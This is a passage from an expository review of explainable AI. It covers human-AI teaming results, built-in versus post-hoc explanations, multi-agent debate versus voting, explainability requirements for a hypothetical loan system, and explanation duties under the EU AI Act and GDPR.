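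Whether the person or the AI was better at the task mattered much more. When people were better, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (*g* = −0.54). In one set of experiments, people classified 81 percent of bird photographs correctly, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, the same kind of AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

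A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covered 420 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images. Again, people working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). This time, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave an explanation (*p* = 0.002).

That finding doesn't show that explanations caused the gain. The researchers compared many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did most of the reading and extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The gain is measured against people working without AI, so it could appear if explanations merely persuaded people to follow an AI that was better than they were.

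### Built-in and post-hoc explanations compared

Recent studies have begun to compare built-in and post-hoc explanations directly. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) measures, without human readers, how well outcomes can be predicted from the explanations alone. Scores give the chance that a predictor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An opaque model scored 0.917, an additive model fitted directly to the data scored 0.900, and a predictor derived from the opaque model's SHAP explanations scored 0.895. The post-hoc explanations therefore contained nearly as much information about the task as the additive model did. The comparison doesn't measure how much of that information a person would absorb, or whether they would notice a fault.

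In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see and correct a model's concepts were right 75 percent of the time. Those who also had maps of the important parts of the image were right 81.7 percent of the time. The study had too few experts to rule out chance, but the result suggests that the two kinds of explanation may work well together. In a larger study with members of the public, correcting concepts raised accuracy only for people using an inaccurate model. The overall gain was not significant, and being able to correct concepts could make people trust the model too much.

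Visible concepts can also make people reject good advice. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) examined cases in which the model's final answer was right but some of its concepts were wrong. Each wrong concept lowered the odds of a correct decision by 28 percent with one form of support, but made almost no difference with another. The analysis was exploratory, and no case had more than two wrong concepts.

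### When checking is cheaper than redoing the task

An explanation can help people catch mistakes if checking it takes less work than doing the task again. Suppose someone uses a program to test whether 8,051 is prime, and it outputs "No, because 83 × 97 = 8,051." The user can check this with one multiplication, while finding the factors by hand could take dozens of divisions. If the program had given 81 and 97, the same multiplication would have revealed the mistake.

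A highlighted phrase in a beer review shows that the review contains some praise, but a reader who wants to know whether the review is positive overall still has to do the whole task by reading the rest. The formula for apartment prices let people check the model's arithmetic, but the arithmetic was correct even when the price was absurd.

A small calculation shows how much the cost of checking matters. Let *p* be the chance that the AI is wrong, *L* the cost of an undetected mistake, *r* the cost of redoing the task and *v* the cost of checking the explanation. The average costs per case are:

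- *pL* for someone who accepts every answer
- *r* for someone who redoes every task
- *v* + *pr* for someone who checks every explanation and redoes the task only when the check fails.

Suppose an AI is wrong one time in ten and each mistake takes 300 minutes to repair. If redoing a task takes 20 minutes and checking an answer takes 3, then accepting answers unchecked takes an average of 30 minutes per task, redoing every task takes 20, and checking every answer and redoing only the wrong ones takes 5. If checking takes 18 minutes, it saves no time over redoing every task. These figures assume that checking catches every mistake, but a person can read a persuasive argument for a wrong answer quickly and still miss the error.

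Explanations can also supply information that people lack. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed the review task of Bansal and colleagues and a study of deceptive texts. All three explanations in the deception study reliably helped, and the value of explanations differed greatly between the two tasks. The paper recommends first testing people without explanations, so that designers can choose explanations that add to what people can already do. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports supporting evidence from an experiment on house prices. With one of the two AI models, people made smaller errors when they saw both SHAP's credits and an explanation based on the value of the information than when they saw only the credits or no explanation.

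People looking for faults in a model have other needs. Although the formula distracted people pricing a single apartment, it helped Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues predict where the model would fail. They saw from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and designed their unusual apartments with this in mind.

### Learning from one explained example

A program can also benefit from its own explanations. In the 1980s researchers developed *explanation-based learning*, in which a program explains one example and keeps the part of the explanation that applies more widely. A textbook case starts with four rules about cups:

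1. An object is a cup if it is stable, a person can lift it and it can hold liquid.
2. An object with a flat bottom is stable.
3. A person can lift an object that is light and has a handle.
4. An object with a hollow that opens upwards can hold liquid.

The program then receives one example of a cup. It is red and light, belongs to Ann, and has a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that opens upwards. The program proves from its rules that this object is a cup. The proof never uses the colour or the owner, so the program drops both and replaces Ann's cup with "any object". It stores a new rule that any light object with a handle, a flat bottom and a hollow that opens upwards is a cup. A program that learned only from examples would need more of them to learn that a cup can be blue or belong to someone else.

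The explanation is built into the program's learning, because without the proof the program would have nothing to generalize. But the new rule was already implied by the old ones, and it would be wrong if they were wrong. The program mainly gains speed, since it can recognize the next such cup in one step. It can lose even that advantage if it stores so many rules that testing them takes longer than working from the original four rules, which researchers called the utility problem.

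### Agents that predicted explanations

Neural networks usually start without such rules, so they have to get explanations from elsewhere. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) trained agents in simulated rooms to find the odd one out of four objects. One object might have a unique colour, while the textures, shapes and sizes all came in pairs, so an agent had to compare all four objects. During training, the simulator described the objects and explained why each choice was right or wrong. The agents had to predict these descriptions and explanations as well as choose objects.

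Agents trained with explanations solved over 90 percent of the tasks. Without explanations, agents partly learned the task in two-dimensional rooms and did little better than chance in three-dimensional ones.

Explanations also affected what the agents learned from ambiguous examples. In one experiment, the correct object in training was unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape and a third in texture. Agents whose explanations had mentioned only shape chose by shape over 85 percent of the time, and the same held for colour and texture, although the training rewards had favoured none of the three.

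Several controls suggest that the content of the explanations mattered. Explanations from unrelated situations did not help agents, and predicting the whole image did not either, although the image contains far more information. Giving agents the explanations as input, instead of making them predict the text, also did not help.

But the explanations came from a simulator that knew the answer, so part of the gain may have come from extra teaching. Lampinen and colleagues accept that other forms of prediction could serve the same purpose, and that with enough data agents could probably learn most of the tasks without explanations. The agents' choices also did not depend on the text they produced, so the experiment does not show that the text faithfully explained those choices.

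These agents had to learn language and the task together, through many repetitions. Language models have since removed much of that obstacle, because they already know the language and can use an explanation in their prompt. Reasoning models also use text they write themselves when they answer, and may depend on it for hard tasks, whereas the agents that Lampinen and colleagues trained needed no explanations after training.

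### Five agents that talk or only vote

Language models can also exchange reasons with one another. In *multi-agent debate*, several agents answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again, and a majority vote usually decides the final answer. Debate often beats a single answer, but a vote among agents that never communicate might do so too. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, compared debate with such a vote, using five copies of the same model. They tried three patterns of communication, each for two, three and five rounds, on seven tests that included arithmetic, medicine and common sense.

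| Average accuracy on the seven tests | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Five agents, best form of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Five agents, vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Debate sometimes made answers much less accurate. In arithmetic, five Qwen agents were right 99 percent of the time when they only voted, but 67 percent of the time after five rounds in which every agent read every response. A few forms of debate did slightly better than voting on some tests, such as the medical test with Qwen. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026. On two of the tests, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights did about as well with voting as with the best debates.

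Choi and colleagues explain the results with a model of how beliefs change. An agent's belief is like a bag with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so the agent answers correctly with probability 0.6. It reads five responses from agents like itself and adds a ball for each. If all five are right, the probability rises to 0.8, and if all five are wrong, it falls to 0.3. On average three are right, which leaves six balls out of ten for the right answer and the probability at 0.6. Mathematicians call such a process a *martingale*.

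This model gives good and bad arguments equal weight, so it leaves out the main reason to exchange explanations. An agent that could recognize a sound argument would move towards the truth on average. In the experiments, however, the agents' average accuracy stayed nearly flat from round to round, which suggests that they could not reliably recognize sound arguments.

In another experiment, the researchers stopped any agent that had found the right answer from changing it, and Qwen's average accuracy rose to between 82 and 84 percent. This shows the possible gain, but the method requires knowing the right answer in advance. More realistic versions, which pushed agents towards the majority's answer, reached about 76 percent, slightly below a plain vote.

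The best way for agents to end a discussion may depend on the task. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) reports that voting improved results by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks, and requiring the agents to agree improved them by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks.

Debate also takes more computation. A vote among five agents takes five responses, while adding two rounds of debate takes fifteen, and every agent has to read the earlier responses too. Fifteen responses would also be enough for a vote among fifteen agents without debate. If there are two possible answers and each agent independently has a 0.6 probability of being right, a majority of five is right 68 percent of the time and a majority of fifteen 79 percent. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller. If most of them favour the same wrong answer, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win.

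### When agents know different things

Omicini's claim concerns agents of different kinds, whereas Choi and colleagues mostly used copies of one model that had all received the same question. In a further test, they gave the agents different roles. When the roles were doctor, psychologist, mathematician and programmer, the best debate scored 84.2 percent on medical questions, compared with 82.4 percent for a vote. With another set of roles, debate scored 89.0 percent on school mathematics, compared with 93.7 percent for a vote. But a role in a prompt doesn't give a model any evidence that the other copies lack.

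The two legal agents in the deposit case did have different knowledge, and exchanging reasons let them settle a case on which a vote would have tied. The results on debate therefore count against the broad claim that agents always need explanations from one another, since agents with the same information can often vote instead. Agents gain more from an exchange when their information differs, although the sender might only need to share a fact, without explaining how it reached its conclusion.

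To find out, researchers could divide the evidence for each question among several agents, so that no agent could answer reliably alone, and compare four arrangements:

- The agents only vote.
- They exchange answers and then vote.
- They exchange answers and evidence.
- They exchange answers, evidence and reasons.

Every arrangement should get the same total amount of computation, so that agents that exchange less can use the remainder for extra attempts. Some questions should have reasons that are easy to check, such as finding the factors of 8,051, and others should not. In some runs, one agent should argue fluently for a wrong answer. If exchanging reasons did no better than exchanging evidence, agents would need to share what they know but not how they reason. If it did better only where the reasons were easy to check, designers should have agents exchange reasons on those tasks and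 evidence, which takes less computation, on the rest.

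## Explanation as a written requirement in software engineering and law

A bank that buys a loan system has to write down its requirements, and the supplier has to show that the system meets them. Software engineers divide requirements into two kinds. A functional requirement states what the system does, such as deciding on loan applications, while a quality (or non-functional) requirement states how well it does it, such as how quickly or securely. Requirements researchers usually treat explainability as a quality requirement.

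Explainability depends on who is asking, so engineers can't test it as directly as they test speed. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) argues that a system is explainable only to certain groups and with respect to certain aspects. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) uses a template with three blanks: the system must be explainable for a target group *G*, in a context *C*, with respect to *X*, the thing that needs explaining.

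A requirement for explanation should be written so that someone can check whether the system meets it. In *From Quality Properties to Practice*, Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026) list ten properties of a well-written explainability requirement, based on earlier literature, three interviews and a survey of 20 practitioners. One is verifiability, which means that the check can be done with an objective test. They also built a tool in which a language model drafts requirements. One draft required explanations that would make the interface of a mathematics app "easier to understand". It didn't specify which parts of the interface were difficult, when the explanations should appear or how anyone could check them. Developers gave it the lowest rating for ease of implementation among the tool's drafts.

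The list leaves out correctness, although practitioners ranked it highly, because the wording alone can't show whether a requirement matches what users need. Asking users may not reveal this either, since people tend to say they want an explanation when someone offers one. Sometimes it is better to remove the need for an explanation. For instance, the bank could publish its debt limit so that fewer people apply for loans they can't get.

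### Two requirements for one loan system

Suppose the bank's first draft reads:

> The loan system must give applicants clear and appropriate explanations of its decisions.

The bank and its supplier could argue indefinitely about whether a system does this. A testable version names the receiver, the situation, the content and the purpose:

> Within ten seconds of refusing a loan, the system must show the applicant a change to at most two facts in her application that would have led it to grant the loan, so that she can decide whether to correct a mistake, reapply or appeal.

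The bank then adds three tests, with invented thresholds:

1. *Truth.* The bank takes 1,000 past refusals, makes the change that each explanation names and runs the system again. The system must grant at least 990 of the loans.
2. *Omission.* The bank changes only the postcode in each application. Wherever this reverses the refusal, the explanation must mention the postcode.
3. *Understanding.* A hundred customers each read one explanation and choose which of two amended applications the system would grant. At least 80 must choose correctly, when guessing would give about 50.

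The third test depends mostly on the wording of the explanation. The other two separate the designs:

| Design | Source of the explanation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three rules, with a trace of the rule that caused the refusal | Built in by structure | Fails for applicants who break two rules |
| Three rules, with a list of every rule the applicant breaks | Built in by structure | Can pass |
| Network with a surrogate rule list | Post-hoc | Fails where the network relies on something else |
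| Network with a program that reruns it on altered applications | Post-hoc | Can pass |

The first row shows that a faithful trace can leave out a reason for refusal. Suppose an applicant has missed a payment and owes half her yearly income. The program stops at the missed-payment rule, so the trace mentions only that rule. If she had made the payment, the program would still have refused her under the debt rule.

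The surrogate is wrong about the applicant with debts of $20,000. Her letter implies that debts of $16,000 would have been low enough, but the network still refuses her at $10,000. A program that reruns the network would find that a different postcode reverses the decision, and would have to report it. The bank would then have to defend its use of postcodes or stop using them.

These tests would still accept true but useless advice, such as to earn ten million dollars a year, so the bank should also limit how large a change the advice can suggest. The bank could also demand a readable structure, but that would need a separate requirement, for example that a loan officer with a printout of the program and a pocket calculator must be able to reproduce any of its decisions within five minutes. The short rule list would meet that requirement, but the network would not.

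### When explanation conflicts with other qualities

*Identifying Explanation Needs* (2025) summarizes a literature review by Chazette and colleagues, which found that explanations can make a system more transparent and easier to learn, but can also harm its performance and security and raise development costs. The bank's requirement could have all of these effects. Rerunning the network thousands of times for each refusal takes computing power, and a fraudster who learns the exact debt limit knows what figure to put on the form.

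Köhl and colleagues proposed drawing explainability and the other qualities in one diagram to reduce such conflicts, according to *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2022). The bank's diagram might show that exact debt limits make explanations better but fraud easier. The bank would still have to decide how much fraud to accept for a clearer letter, but it would face that choice before signing the contract.

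### The four NIST principles

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published a more general set of demands. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, propose the following:

- *Explanation.* The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- *Meaningful.* The intended receivers understand the explanation.
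- *Explanation accuracy.* The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
- *Knowledge limits.* The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The explanation principle sets no standard of quality, so the bank's misleading letter would satisfy it. The bank's understanding test covers the second principle, and its truth and omission tests cover part of the third. Its requirement does not cover knowledge limits. Phillips and colleagues give the example of a bird-identification program that receives a picture of an apple and should answer that it found no bird. The bank could likewise require the system to pass unfamiliar cases, such as an applicant with income in a foreign currency, to a loan officer, and test it with a hundred such cases.

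NIST sets no thresholds, and Phillips and colleagues accept that accuracy and meaning can conflict. For example, a tornado warning that tells people to take action leaves out nearly everything about the forecast, but a fuller one might be harder to act on. They also accept that some systems may not need explanations. Their principles apply to every AI technique, and they discuss readable models and post-hoc explanations as two ways of explaining a system.

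### Systems with several components

The bank's requirement has another gap if the loan system has more than one part. Suppose a neural network reads an applicant's payslips and passes her income to the three rules. She earns $40,000 and owes $6,000, but the network misreads her income as $14,000. Her debts then appear to be 43 percent of her income, so the rules reject her application. The explanation she receives is that debts of $5,600 would have been low enough. This explanation passes the truth test, because the system would have granted the loan at that level of debt, but it omits the misread income.

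Winikoff, in *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, argues that explaining single components is necessary but not enough to explain a whole system. He imagines an investigator asking a self-driving car why it didn't stop before it hit a pedestrian. The car answers that another car was close behind it and that it could not perform an alternative manoeuvre. The investigator questions the second part of that answer and eventually learns that the image-processing component had failed to recognize the pedestrian as human, because packages he was carrying obscured him.

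Winikoff proposes giving each component its own explainer and its own recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. The user asks questions through a single interface, which passes them on. When a decision in one component depended on information from another, the answer includes a reference to that other component, so the interface can send the next question there. In the loan case, the explanation would show that the income of $14,000 came from the payslip reader, and the applicant could spot the error at once.

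This proposal has not been tested, and Winikoff lists several unsolved problems. Recorders might have to store a great deal of data, and engineers have to protect them from tampering. It can also be hard to decide which component should answer a question about something the system did not do, because that option may never have reached any recorder. XPLAIN's design record linked each step to its reasons, but one program wrote the whole adviser. A system assembled from several suppliers' components has no such shared record unless the buyer demands one.

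### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used for certain purposes listed in Annex III, such as credit assessment, and AI in certain regulated products. Article 13 requires the companies that supply these systems (*providers*) to design them to be transparent enough that the organisations using them (*deployers*) can interpret the output and use it properly.

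Article 86 lets a person affected by a decision demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". It covers most Annex III systems and applies when a deployer bases a decision on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. A bank can't avoid this by having a loan officer sign every refusal, because Article 86 covers decisions based on the system's output even when a person makes them. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that the supplier doesn't have to answer applicants but must give the bank the information it needs in the instructions that Article 13 requires.

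An amending regulation postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, they now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses with the December 2027 date, so Article 13 does not yet bind the supplier of the bank's network.

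The date for Article 86, originally 2 August 2026, is less clear. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, in *Digital Omnibus AI*, warns against assuming that every date has moved, because the new dates concern the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation already applies. But the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk are among the postponed sections. A bank could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules take effect in December 2027, though a cautious bank would prepare its explanations now.

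### A refused phone contract

Applicants in the EU have an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). When a company makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interpreted that phrase in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

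A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When she asked how it had assessed her, the firm said it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight, and it refused to reveal more because of trade secrets. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the score the firm disclosed to her indicated very good credit, although its actual assessment had led to the refusal. If so, the firm's answer was misleading in the same way as the bank's letter.

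An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the firm should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that she has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, and the complexity of the system doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The judges suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far different data about her would have changed the result, which is close to the bank's testable requirement. If the real assessment differed from the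 one that Dun & Bradstreet reported, the company has to explain how it reached the real one.

A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. Austria can't have a general rule that excludes trade secrets from an applicant's right of access.

Law firms summarize the ruling differently. Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) describes a duty to provide "detailed information on the data and formulas". A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* says that handing over a formula or an algorithm would not comply. The judgment supports A&O Shearman where the formula is complex, but it doesn't rule out sending a simple one, so the bank could probably send an applicant its three rules. An authority or court may still need to see a complex formula to settle a dispute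 about trade secrets.

The right itself may change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the European Commission has also proposed amendments to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation in mid-2026.

### Whether the law demands a readable model

Article 13 comes closest to requiring that explanation be built into a system's structure, because it concerns how providers design the system. On a strict reading, deployers can interpret an output properly only if they can follow the computation behind it. A looser reading would let a provider comply by designing a network together with a post-hoc explainer and clear instructions. The looser reading fits better, since Article 13 describes what deployers must be able to do and doesn't prescribe a type of model. Article 86 requires even less about the computation, only an explanation of the system's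 role and the main elements of the decision.

The 2025 ruling also allows two readings. The words "actually applied" support Rudin's view that only a readable model can reliably supply the true reasons. But the judges were also willing to accept an explanation of how different data would have changed the result, which a program can work out by rerunning an opaque network. The ruling therefore requires a true and understandable explanation, but not a readable model. A surrogate that names the wrong factor would fail on either reading.

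The EU texts build explanation in only by requiring it, and neither they nor the NIST principles favour symbolic methods. A full trace from a program with thousands of rules could break the GDPR, because it would describe every step in detail. A short rule list does make compliance cheaper, since the bank can read the true reason for a decision from the rules without a separate program.

The legal duties are also much harder to test than the bank's requirement. Obaidi and colleagues advise engineers to avoid words that nobody can measure, and the duties rely on two such words, "meaningful" and "intelligible." *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (2021), written about the draft AI Act, argues that explanation must be defined before explainability can be measured, and finds that philosophers offer several competing definitions. It is easier to check whether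 an explanation is true. A data protection authority can demand all the information it needs from a company, so it could have the system rerun with the change named in a refusal letter, whether the system contains three rules or a neural network.
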